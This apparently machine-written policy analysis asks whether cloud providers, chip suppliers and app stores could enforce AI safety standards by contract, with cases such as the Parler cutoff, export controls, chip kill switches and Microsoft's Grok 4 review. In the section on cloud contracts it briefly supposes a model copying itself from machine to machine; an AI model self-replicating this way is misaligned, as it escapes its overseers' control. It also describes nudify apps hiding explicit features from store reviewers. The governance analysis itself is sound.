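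Microsoft places one limit on how customers develop models. Its *For Online Services* terms, in a copy from February 2025, prohibit customers from using its generative AI to produce training data for models that do much the same thing as a Microsoft AI service. A cloud company can evidently write contract terms about how others train AI when its own business is at stake.

Google Cloud's general bans are much like Amazon's, and cover distributing viruses and promoting terrorism, among other things. Google Cloud applies them to customers that use its AI agents, and adds guidelines for using agents safely. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* covers people who use generative AI in Google's own products.

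None of these public terms requires a developer to publish a safety framework, test its own model for dangerous abilities or hire an auditor. The largest developers probably negotiate private contracts, which could have stricter or looser terms.

The providers' remedies are much stronger than their safety rules. AWS can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS's services or to anyone else, or could expose AWS or others to liability. It can also end the standard agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. AWS gives customers two business days to remove prohibited content before it acts, or less if the content is illegal or threatens its services. Microsoft promises to suspend a service only as far as reasonably necessary, and normally to give notice first. According to ConductAtlas, a site that summarises companies'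 terms, Google Cloud may suspend a customer that leaves a violation unresolved for 24 hours.

AWS has two other contractual powers that would help it enforce a safety standard. It can change its standard agreement by posting a new version on its website, and it can require customers to supply information it reasonably requests to verify their compliance. Under these existing powers, AWS could add a duty to test large models and ask for the test reports. Cloud terms also contain a simple pass-through clause. Microsoft, for example, makes its customers responsible for ensuring that their own users follow the acceptable-use policy.

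Cloud providers have nothing like Mastercard's rising scale of fines. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could fine a customer, reduce its computing power or switch off a single job. Reducing computing power is probably the best option, because it hurts the developer in proportion to how much computing power it needs. It also avoids the rule against contractual penalties, which makes large fines hard to defend in court.

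### Customers that cloud providers have cut off

Cloud providers have dropped controversial customers before, though not, as far as is publicly known, a frontier developer for neglecting safety.

AWS stopped hosting WikiLeaks on 1 December 2010, days after the site began publishing American diplomatic cables. Amazon said WikiLeaks had broken its terms by publishing material it had no rights to and by putting people at risk. Senator Joe Lieberman's staff had contacted Amazon about the site, but the company denied that a government inquiry was the reason it dropped WikiLeaks. WikiLeaks soon moved to servers in Europe.

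Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, took longer to recover. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, AWS told Parler on 9 January that it would suspend its service at the end of the next day. AWS said it had reported 98 posts that encouraged violence in the previous weeks, and that Parler couldn't moderate its users effectively. Parler sued, claiming among other things that AWS had broken the contract and conspired with Twitter, a competitor. On 21 January, a federal judge in Seattle refused to order AWS to restore the service. She found little evidence of a conspiracy and thought Parler was unlikely to win on the contract, which let AWS suspend a customer in breach.

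Parler returned with a new host in mid-February, after about five weeks offline. Apple and Google had also removed its app from their stores, and other suppliers had dropped it. A frontier developer might need longer to recover, because 50,000 connected AI chips are much harder to find than the ordinary servers a social network can run on.

AWS could judge Parler by reading its public posts, but Microsoft had a harder task in 2025. On 6 August, the *Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

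Microsoft said it hadn't looked at the customer's content. It had relied on its own business records, which showed, for example, how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands. This supports Heim and colleagues' view that a provider can learn something useful without reading customers' data. But Microsoft knew what to look for because journalists had told it. Its earlier review, published in May, had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

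Microsoft's cutoff came 50 days after the *Guardian*'s story. The newspaper reported that the unit had moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers within days of the story, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use AWS instead. A frontier developer with warning of a dispute could copy its models and data just as easily, though it would have more trouble finding enough chips.

In all three cases, the provider acted only after the customer had become notorious, as the card brands did with Pornhub.

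### Contracts, shareholdings and private data centres

OpenAI buys computing power from several companies. The table lists its largest commitments to cloud providers announced or reported between September 2025 and February 2026. These commitments cover different periods, and some may have changed since, so the shares are rough.

| Provider | OpenAI's commitment | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
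| Oracle | About $300 billion | 42% |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | 35% |
| AWS | $138 billion | 19% |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | 3% |

No provider has more than half of the business. If AWS cut OpenAI off, OpenAI would lose roughly a fifth of this planned capacity. That would hurt, but the company could move its most important training run to another provider and delay less urgent work.

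Anthropic also spreads its work across rival clouds. It trains models on Amazon's chips, agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's, and in November committed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. Moving between types of chip takes engineering work, but Anthropic has already done much of it. European law is making it easier for customers to switch cloud providers, and AWS has added terms on switching for customers in the European Union and the United Kingdom.

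The size of these contracts makes providers reluctant to lose them. In January 2026, Microsoft told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion in contracted future commercial revenue. No card brand depends on a single merchant to this extent.

The inequality for gatekeepers shows how much harm a provider would have to expect before it acted. OpenAI's commitment to AWS averages about $17 billion a year over eight years. If AWS keeps 20% of that as profit, dropping OpenAI would cost it $3.4 billion a year. Suppose AWS also thinks that OpenAI's failure to follow a safety standard creates a 1% annual chance of a disaster, and that cutting OpenAI off would remove this risk. Even without legal costs, cutting OpenAI off would make financial sense only if the disaster would cost AWS itself more than $340 billion.

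The answer changes if AI chips are scarce. If AWS could quickly rent 90% of the same chips to other customers at the same price, its lost profit would fall to $340 million a year, and the break-even harm would fall to $34 billion. A chip shortage therefore helps enforcement in two ways, because the provider can easily find other customers and the developer struggles to find another provider.

Even $34 billion is far more than AWS is likely to pay for harm caused by a customer's model. Its standard agreement requires customers to cover its losses when outsiders sue over the customers' use of the service. Cloud providers also face no equivalent of the card brands' loss recovery that would make them pay for such harm.

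Under its standard terms, AWS would face little legal risk from enforcing safety requirements. Neither side can claim lost profits from the other, and most other claims can't exceed what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Antitrust law is a bigger worry, because Microsoft, Google and Amazon also develop AI models that compete with their customers' models.

Cloud providers' shareholdings in AI developers complicate their incentives further. In October 2025 Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and it had already put $8 billion into Anthropic. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court documents that the *New York Times* obtained.

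Heim and colleagues worry that such ties give providers and developers "unusually strong incentives" to collude on false reports, since both profit from rapid progress. If a cutoff reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, Microsoft's stake in the company would lose $13.5 billion, and Microsoft would also lose the rent.

But a shareholder also loses money if the company has a disaster. Suppose an accident would halve OpenAI's value, and a proper testing programme would cut the yearly chance of such an accident by one percentage point. The programme would save Microsoft an expected $675 million a year. On these invented figures, Microsoft has good reason to insist on the tests, though it also has a strong reason never to carry out a threat of termination. It would probably prefer to raise the matter privately with OpenAI's managers.

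Contracts have even less effect on developers that own their data centres. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres, Meta has built data centres for its AI work, and xAI built a large one in Memphis in 2024. Google Cloud could write a safety term for Google's own researchers, but only the parent company could enforce it. Heim and colleagues deliberately include such companies in their proposal. This makes sense for a legal duty, because a government can require the same records from a company's internal data centre as from a public cloud.

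Strict terms could also push more developers to build their own data centres. Anthropic announced plans in November 2025 to spend $50 billion on American data centres with the infrastructure company Fluidstack, presumably for commercial reasons. A provider that demanded audits and threatened to pause training runs would give developers another reason to build, and it could no longer monitor the largest training runs of those that left.

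### Where a cloud contract could work

Cloud providers are stronger than card brands on some of the conditions for private enforcement and weaker on others.

| Condition | Cloud providers and frontier developers |
|---|---|
| The service has few substitutes | Met in the middle of a large run, much less so over several years, and unmet for developers with their own data centres |
| The gatekeeper bears the harm | Partly met for security failures and through shareholdings, otherwise unmet |
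| Someone can see breaches and trace them | Met for attacks launched from the provider's machines, rarely for other harm |
| Someone can check compliance | Met for the size of a run, unmet for safety without outside testers |
| Sanctions are graduated | Possible: a provider can pause or slow a single job |
| No single customer is too large to lose | Unmet for the largest developers |
| Rival gatekeepers apply the same rule | Unmet, and providers can't safely agree on a joint refusal |

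The best case for the proposal begins with security. A developer with weak passwords endangers its own model and may also give intruders a way into the provider's systems. If a model started copying itself from machine to machine, the provider would have to clean up the damage and explain it to other customers. AWS could already suspend the developer immediately under its clause on security risks. A provider therefore has its own reason to demand strong protection for large models, and its engineers have the expertise to judge whether a customer has it.

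A provider could go further by demanding an outside certificate of safety testing before it rented out more than, say, 20,000 connected chips. It wouldn't need to understand the tests, just as Mastercard doesn't need to inspect a gambling site's age checks itself. Only a few customers rent that many chips, so the paperwork would be light, and the provider could credibly threaten to pause a run partway through if a report was missing. The rule would most affect a medium-sized developer that depends on one provider and can't afford a data centre. If such a company paid $500 million a year and would need six months to find as many chips elsewhere, it would probably buy the certificate.

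Larger AI developers could refuse a cloud provider's safety terms. OpenAI could threaten to move billions of dollars of work to another cloud, and Google and xAI could keep using their own data centers. A purely contractual scheme would then burden developers trying to catch up but not several of the most capable ones, unless those companies accepted the same terms voluntarily.

Security terms and identity checks on customers that rent very large clusters are therefore worth adopting even without a law. For safety testing, cloud providers would be useful enforcers of a rule if somebody else wrote it and it applied to every large data centre, whoever owned it. Contracts between providers and their customers can't create a rule that broad.

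## Whether chip suppliers could enforce safety terms

A developer that owns its data centres can avoid a cloud provider's terms, but it still needs chips, and a handful of companies control the supply of the best ones. But these suppliers sell a chip once, see little of what the buyer does with it, and bear almost none of the harm if the buyer's model is dangerous. American export controls show that denying chips can slow a developer, though the controls rely on legal powers that no private supplier has.

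### From ASML's machines to a developer's data centre

ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses these machines to make chips that other companies design. Nvidia designs most of the chips sold for training AI models and sells them largely through server makers and cloud companies.

| Stage | Largest company | Approximate share | Alternatives |
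|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML | 100% | None |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC | 70% of revenue in mid-2025 | Samsung, Intel, China's SMIC |
| Fast memory for AI chips | SK Hynix | 60% in mid-2025 | Samsung, Micron |
| AI chips | Nvidia | 80% to 90% of sales in 2025 | AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei |

Nvidia's share is smaller if the count includes chips that companies design for their own use. Around the start of 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips provided roughly 60% of the world's AI computing power and that Google's and Amazon's chips provided much of the rest.

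*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argues that this concentration makes chips easier to govern than data or algorithms. A chip is also a physical object, so a supplier can withhold it. But the paper is mainly about what governments could do.

Developers are also reducing their dependence on Nvidia. Google already uses its own chips. In September and October 2025, OpenAI announced plans for 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 10 gigawatts of chips it is designing with Broadcom, and 6 gigawatts of AMD chips. Nvidia would supply 38% of that total, though such plans often change.

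A developer that designs its own chips still depends on TSMC, which makes most of the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's, AMD's and Google's. TSMC is therefore harder to replace than Nvidia, but also further from the developer in the supply chain. It knows who designed a chip but not necessarily who will train a model on it. A safety term from TSMC might have to pass through Nvidia, a server maker and a cloud provider before it reached the developer. ASML is one step further away and can't tell which chips its machines will print.

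### What a supplier can withhold after the sale

A card network can cut off a merchant at any moment because the merchant needs its approval for every payment, whereas a chip works for years without its supplier's permission.

The law also limits a seller's control over what it has sold. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that a company's patent rights in a product end when it sells the product. Lexmark therefore couldn't use patent law to stop other firms from refilling its used printer cartridges. A contract can still restrict the first buyer, but it generally doesn't bind later buyers who haven't agreed to it.

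A chip supplier that wants to enforce safety terms therefore needs something that the developer will want after the sale.

| Lever | What the supplier could withhold | When it would hurt | How the developer could cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future allocation | Chips not yet delivered | Over several months | Buy other chips or rent from a cloud provider |
| Software licences | The right to use drivers and programming tools | After 30 days or less on paper, much later in practice | Go to court, or move to other chips |
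| Updates | Security fixes and new features | Over several months | Keep the old version |
| Support | Engineers and spare parts | Over weeks or months | Use its own engineers and stock spares |
| Financing | The next investment or loan | At the next funding round | Find other investors |

Chip suppliers could probably enforce safety terms most effectively by withholding future deliveries. Suppose a developer runs 500,000 Nvidia chips and expects another 500,000 in equal monthly deliveries over the next year. Nvidia then stops the deliveries because the developer skipped a safety test. The table shows how much of its planned computing power the developer would lack.

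| Time since deliveries stopped | If the new chips are as fast as the old ones | If they are twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Almost none | Almost none |
| 3 months | 20% | 33% |
| 6 months | 33% | 50% |
| 12 months | 50% | 67% |

A developer that lost half its planned computing power could fall behind the leading developers. But it could still finish the model it was already training, which may be the one that worried Nvidia. It could also rent Nvidia chips from a cloud provider, unless Nvidia persuaded cloud providers to refuse it too.

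Withholding support would work more slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, faulty chips interrupted the run 148 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, which overstates the damage, Meta would have lost about 6% of its chips in a year at that rate.

If Nvidia punished a careless developer by withholding updates, the developer could become less safe, because missing the latest security fixes would make it easier for hackers to break in and steal its model.

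Chip suppliers have some influence over their customers because they have invested heavily in them. Nvidia invested its growing cash reserves in cloud providers, suppliers and the largest AI developers, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and in February 2026 it agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI.

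An investor can attach conditions, such as a safety audit, to each instalment. But Nvidia's $30 billion was only 27% of the $110 billion OpenAI announced in that round, and the rest came from Amazon and SoftBank. AMD went even further to win business, giving OpenAI the right in October 2025 to buy up to about 10% of AMD for a cent a share if OpenAI bought enough chips and AMD's share price rose far enough. A supplier that pays this much for a customer is unlikely to refuse to sell to it over a missed safety test.

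### What Nvidia's software licences require

A computer needs a program called a driver to control a chip, and most programmers who write software for Nvidia's chips use a set of tools called CUDA. Nvidia licenses both instead of selling them, so it keeps some legal control after the chips are sold.

Nvidia's driver licence ends automatically, without notice, if the user breaks any of its terms, and the user must then destroy every copy of the driver. Nvidia's *EULA* (2025), which covers CUDA, normally gives users 30 days after notice to fix a violation. Nvidia can also end the CUDA licence if it stops offering the software in a country or decides that continued use is no longer "commercially viable".

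Nvidia's terms for its paid business software are more detailed, and some resemble the card brands' rules (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia can audit a customer once a year, or more often if it has found a violation before. A customer that has materially broken the terms must pay for the audit. A pass-through clause requires customers to bind their own users to terms at least as protective as Nvidia's. The software may collect data to check compliance, and a customer that doesn't fix a material breach within 30 days can lose its licence.

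Nvidia has written much of the enforcement procedure, but it has almost no safety standard to enforce. Its business licence requires customers to follow *Trustworthy AI* (2024), a page of about 150 words. There, Nvidia "encourages" customers to take reasonable measures to reduce harm, but prohibits only uses that break the law. A developer could train an extremely capable model without testing it and still comply, unless a law requires the test.

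Nvidia's licences are much stricter where its own sales are at stake. They forbid customers from using the driver software for GeForce, its cheaper gaming chips, in data centres. Customers may use CUDA only to develop applications for Nvidia's chips, and may not reverse engineer its output to run it on a competitor's chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* suggests that Nvidia was trying to stop projects such as ZLUDA, and perhaps some Chinese chipmakers, from running CUDA programs on other hardware. These restrictions also make it more expensive for developers to switch to another supplier.

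Software that a developer has already installed keeps working after Nvidia ends the licence. Nvidia would have to persuade the developer to stop using it or seek a court order, which could take months. The sanction is also extreme, because a developer that obeyed would have to shut down every Nvidia chip it owned, including those serving hospitals and other customers who had done nothing wrong. Nvidia would probably never end a licence over a minor breach such as a late test report.

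### Location checks and remote switches

A supplier could keep more control by building it into the chip. Location verification is the simplest version. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

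Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a server in Singapore, and the server gets the chip's reply 8 milliseconds after contacting it. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond, so the signal covered at most 2,400 km there and back. The chip is therefore within 1,200 km of the server and can't be in Shenzhen or Beijing. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because either distance or a congested network could cause it.

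In December 2025, Nvidia announced software that lets customers monitor their chips, including their location. It is optional, so smugglers can leave it uninstalled. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan US bill introduced in May 2025, would make tracking technology compulsory, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. Location checks would help against smuggling, but they don't show what a chip is training, so they wouldn't reveal a dangerous model running on chips in a permitted location.

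Other controls could limit how people use chips. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield suggest chips that can make fast connections to only a few other chips, which would make them hard to use for a large training run. They also describe a "start switch" that several parties would have to approve, much like the locks on some nuclear weapons. They call the switch speculative, and the chips with limited connections did not exist in 2024.

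A supplier could also sell chips that needed a new digital permit every month to run at full speed. This would make the arrangement more like a payment network, because the supplier could stop renewing the permit at any time. Nvidia already does something similar with its vGPU software, which lets several virtual computers share a chip and slows down if it can't get a valid licence.

Nvidia strongly opposes remote switches in the chips themselves. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that the switches would help hackers and create a single point of failure. It compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the serious flaws researchers found in the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device with built-in government access. Nvidia accepts optional software that customers know about and control.

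The security objection is serious, since anyone who gained control of a universal switch could shut down data centres around the world. It is weaker against a permit that the customer knowingly agrees to in a contract, although hackers could attack that system too. Nvidia also points out that its chips run medical scanners and air traffic radar, but a supplier could limit the permits to chips sold for large AI clusters.

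Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object. China's internet regulator summoned it to explain whether its H20 chips had backdoors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. Foreign customers would probably be even more suspicious of a chip that Nvidia could openly disable. A secret switch could also break Nvidia's contract with business customers, in which it promises that, to its knowledge, its software contains no malicious "disabling code".

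### What export controls have achieved

Since October 2022, the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These restrictions are the best available test of whether denying chips can change what an AI developer does, although they are meant to hold back Chinese AI rather than make it safer.

The government has also shown how a seller could attach conditions to a sale. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set conditions for some chip sales to China. The buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. Exporters must also show that the total computing power they send is no more than 50% of what they ship to American customers for use in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License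 Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. A private seller could copy the screening and the laboratory test, but the test only confirms what the chips can do, not whether a buyer's model is safe.

Many Chinese companies used chips in other countries instead. BIS explained on 31 May 2026 that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company even if it receives them outside China, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But even BIS, a government agency, did not use that guidance to make legitimate data centres stop using or servicing the chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

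Two months later, the White House accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of evading the controls. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, probably to train its models. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. The accusation is unproven, but despite nearly four years of controls, Moonshot had just released a model that impressed Silicon Valley.

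Nvidia evidently can't keep track of all its chips after it sells them. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

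On 19 November 2026, the government extended the controls to remote access. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which for an ordinary AI chip is roughly:

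performance = peak speed in trillions of operations a second × length of each number in bits

An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so the rule applies above roughly 760 H100s. That threshold is low, since 760 H100s would need about 12 years to perform 10²⁶ operations at the efficiency assumed for cloud training runs. BIS also counts linked data centres together, so a provider can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work between them. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

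Moonshot expects the rule to hurt it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if the company loses all its overseas computing power. A rival, Z.AI, may have to delay its next flagship model until 2027, but that model was already late, partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also attributes Chinese developers' troubles to the US government and their American rivals.

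These are forecasts made within days of the rule taking effect, and the companies may adapt. Z.AI has already released a smaller model and says its new design lets it match models about three to four times its size. It therefore seems that losing access to chips could delay a capable developer by months but probably not stop it.

### What a private contract would lack

The November rule applies to any company that holds the chips, even if it took no part in the original sale. A data centre in Malaysia that buys second-hand chips and rents them to a Chinese developer may need a licence. Nvidia couldn't impose the same duty by contract on a company that had never agreed to its terms.

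The government can also bind every supplier at once. If only Nvidia required a safety certificate, a developer without one could buy from AMD instead, and an agreement between the two companies to refuse such developers could violate antitrust law. American export law covers both companies, as well as many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

Export law and a supplier's contract differ most in how they punish violations. Someone who deliberately breaks American export law can face up to 20 years in prison, and the government can seize shipments and compel witnesses to testify. Nvidia can sue for damages, but it would struggle to show that a skipped safety test had cost it anything. Smugglers have kept operating despite the threat of prison, so a private ban on resale would probably be even easier to evade.

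### The conditions applied to chip suppliers

| Condition | Chip suppliers and frontier developers |
|---|---|
| The service has few substitutes | Met for ASML and TSMC, partly met for Nvidia |
| The gatekeeper bears the harm | Unmet, apart from shareholdings |
| Someone can see breaches and trace them | Mostly unmet, because the supplier rarely sees how buyers use its chips |
| Someone can check compliance | Possible for a chip's location, unmet for safety without outside testers |
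| Sanctions are graduated | Partly met: a supplier can delay deliveries or reduce support |
| No single customer is too large to lose | Met only while chips are scarce |
| Rival gatekeepers apply the same rule | Unmet without a law |

Chip suppliers, like cloud providers, lose less money by refusing a customer when supply is scarce. After the November rule, data centres in Asia began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by only 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 some weeks later, according to The Business Times. This early evidence is limited, because the price may fall further as existing contracts end and other things also affect it. But for now, there seem to be enough other buyers that refusing some customers loses suppliers fairly little.

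Nvidia has very little reason to refuse to sell chips, even where refusing would cost it little. It limits its liability to $10 under the CUDA licence and $5 under the driver licence, and requires business customers to cover claims that arise from products they build with its software. Its shareholdings give it only slightly more reason. On the same assumptions as for Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, proper testing would save Nvidia an average of $150 million a year on its $30 billion investment in OpenAI. If OpenAI bought $30 billion of Nvidia's chips a year and Nvidia kept 60% of that as profit, Nvidia would earn $150 million from those sales in about three days.

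Chinese developers would be even harder to reach. The law already denies them most of the best chips, so a private supplier has little left to withhold. They can also avoid Nvidia's safety terms by using smuggled chips or buying from Huawei. If American suppliers applied strict terms only to their legitimate customers, those customers would also complain that they were losing ground to China.

When a developer places a very large order, a supplier could still ask for an independent certificate of good security before delivery and move developers without one down the waiting list. Nvidia could afford this mild sanction while chips were scarce, and it would reach some developers that own their data centres. It would not affect Google's models, which run on Google's own chips.

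Only TSMC could impose terms on both Google and Nvidia's customers, and it has no more reason than Nvidia to judge whether a model is safe. If a government required safety certificates for large clusters, TSMC and Nvidia could help enforce the requirement by refusing to supply anyone without a certificate. Without such a law, chip suppliers are less suited to enforcing safety standards than cloud providers, which can at least pause a training run.

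## Whether model distributors and app stores could refuse unsafe models

A model distributor can test a finished model before offering it, whereas a chip supplier sells its product before the model exists. In 2025, Microsoft kept xAI's Grok 4 from most of its cloud customers while running safety tests. In January 2026, Apple threatened to remove the Grok app over sexual deepfakes, and approved it only after xAI made changes. But xAI could still sell Grok on its own website throughout. A distributor also can't recall an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to copy and run.

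### Routes from a developer to its users

Frontier developers usually sell through several routes at once. What a distributor can stop depends largely on who runs the model.

| Route | Example | Who runs the model | What a refusal stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own website and API | ChatGPT | The developer | Nothing, because there is no distributor |
| Cloud marketplace | Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry, Google Cloud | Usually the cloud provider | All use through that cloud |
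| Routing service | OpenRouter | The developer or a hosting company | Use through that service |
| Repository | Hugging Face | Whoever downloads it | New downloads from that site |
| App store | Apple's App Store, Google Play | Usually the developer | New installations and updates |

Nobody seems to publish a full count of use through each route, but older figures suggest that routing services are small next to direct sales. In October 2025, OpenAI said its API handled 6 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a minute, or about 8.6 trillion a day. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many developers' models, handled roughly 1 trillion a day around that time.

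Hugging Face hosted more than 2 million models by the end of 2025, most of them small or adapted from other models. Apple says its App Store has more than a billion users, but that figure includes people who have never downloaded an AI app.

### What distributors require

A distributor could demand evidence of safety before it lists a model, and impose further duties afterwards. Some of these demands have precedents.

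| Demand | When | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Results of safety tests | Before listing | Microsoft's tests of Grok 4 |
| Documentation of the model | Before listing | Apple's demand that medical apps disclose their data and methods |
| A published safety framework | Before listing | No close example |
| Notice of serious incidents | After listing | No close example |
| Withdrawal of the model | After listing | Removal from an app store |

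Apple's detailed *App Review Guidelines* regulate apps more than the models behind them. An app with user-generated content must filter objectionable material, let users report it, be able to block abusive users, and publish contact details. The developer must respond to users' reports, but this rule doesn't require the developer to forward them to Apple.

On 16 October 2026, Apple extended the wording to "AI content creation apps" and named nonconsensual intimate imagery as one of the problems. Developers who lack proper safeguards or don't fix a violation after notice may now be violating Apple's code of conduct. Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, points out that Apple's announcement was stronger than the rule. Apple announced that apps must "proactively prevent and remove" such images, but the rule mostly repeats the older list of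 safeguards.

Apple is stricter about medicine. It rejects apps that make health measurements if it can't validate their accuracy or method. It accepts drug dosage calculators only if they come from bodies such as hospitals and drug manufacturers or have a regulator's approval. Apple also asks for proof of regulatory clearance if an app works with medical hardware, according to its *App Review* page. It could ask for a certificate of AI safety testing in the same way.

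Google Play bans "apps that claim to undress people or see through clothing", even as a joke, according to 9to5Mac. Hugging Face forbids some harmful content, but users can upload a model without completing a model card, the usual summary of a model's purpose, training and limits. OpenRouter's instructions for companies that want to be listed have mainly covered prices, technical compatibility and payment. None of these distributors appears to require an outside test for dangerous abilities.

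### Microsoft's delay of Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, days after its chatbot had posted praise of Hitler on X. Microsoft normally offers OpenAI's new models on its marketplace as soon as they come out. With Grok 4, its testers spent July trying to provoke unsafe behaviour. One source called some of the early results "very ugly", according to Dataconomy (2025), and Microsoft planned a private preview instead of a general release.

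Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* reports that Microsoft opened the model to all its marketplace customers around the end of September, nearly 12 weeks after xAI launched it. Microsoft said it had worked closely with xAI over the previous month and put Grok 4 through a suite of safety tests.

Microsoft's review of xAI's model is probably the best example of a distributor checking a frontier model for itself. Microsoft had the staff to test the model and a commercial reason to do so, because a bank whose customer service chatbot praised Hitler would complain to Microsoft as well as xAI. A hidden ability to help with a cyberattack would embarrass the bank much less, so Microsoft would have less reason to delay listing a model because of it.

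Microsoft also didn't say in advance what result would make it refuse the model. A published threshold would have protected Microsoft from the suspicion that it was favouring OpenAI, in which it owned a large stake.

### How an app store resembles a card brand

An app store, like a card brand, publishes rules for a great many businesses and can exclude those that break them. It also earns money from the businesses it polices. Apple and Google take up to 30% of what customers spend in apps, according to Android Authority, while a card brand keeps far less than 1% of each payment.

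App stores have two advantages over card brands. They contract directly with each developer, so they don't need to work through acquirers. Apple also reviews every app before anyone can download it, while Visa has never inspected most of the shops that take its cards.

Apple also has a pass-through clause, which makes app makers responsible for everything in their apps, including software from other companies. If Apple required a safety certificate for the model behind every AI app, thousands of app makers would have to ask their model suppliers for one. A frontier developer that ignored the requirement could lose those customers too.

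Some of the stores' checks are as weak as a PCI DSS questionnaire. Both base an app's age rating on the developer's description of it, so a dishonest developer can get an adult app rated suitable for children.

### The removal of "nudify" apps

Nudify apps use AI to make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. Apple's and Google's app stores already banned these apps when *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* identified dozens of them there at the start of 2026. Tech Transparency Project, the American watchdog that published the report, released two more investigations that year.

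| Month in 2026 | What outsiders found | What the stores did |
|---|---|---|
| January | 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's | Apple removed 24 and Google suspended several |
| April | Searches and adverts that led users to such apps | Apple removed 15 and Google removed 7 |
| July | 8 apps in Apple's store and 5 in Google's | Apple said it had removed 3 |
| October | 135 apps that a 13-year-old's accounts could reach in the two stores | Apple rewrote its rules and Google suspended some apps |
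| November | A network of more than 400 linked apps and websites | Apple removed 19 |

The removal figures for January, April and November come from Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*, International Business Times UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* and AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). Each time, the stores acted after a watchdog, journalist or public official complained. Apple announced its October rules three days after the watchdog asked it for comment.

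According to Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), the 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. At the full 30% commission, the stores would have earned about $1.2 billion. But the researchers found the apps partly by searching for terms such as "AI photo editor", so much of the revenue probably came from ordinary photo and video editing. Apps also stayed usable on the researchers' test phones after the stores removed them.

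Many of these apps got past reviewers by hiding what they did. WIRED's investigation, quoted in Tsai's *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (2026), describes apps that posed as language tutors or workout coaches. Once installed, the apps sent details such as the user's location and language to a server, which controlled whether the user saw the innocent version or the explicit one. Clicking an advert on one of Meta's platforms seemed to trigger the explicit version.

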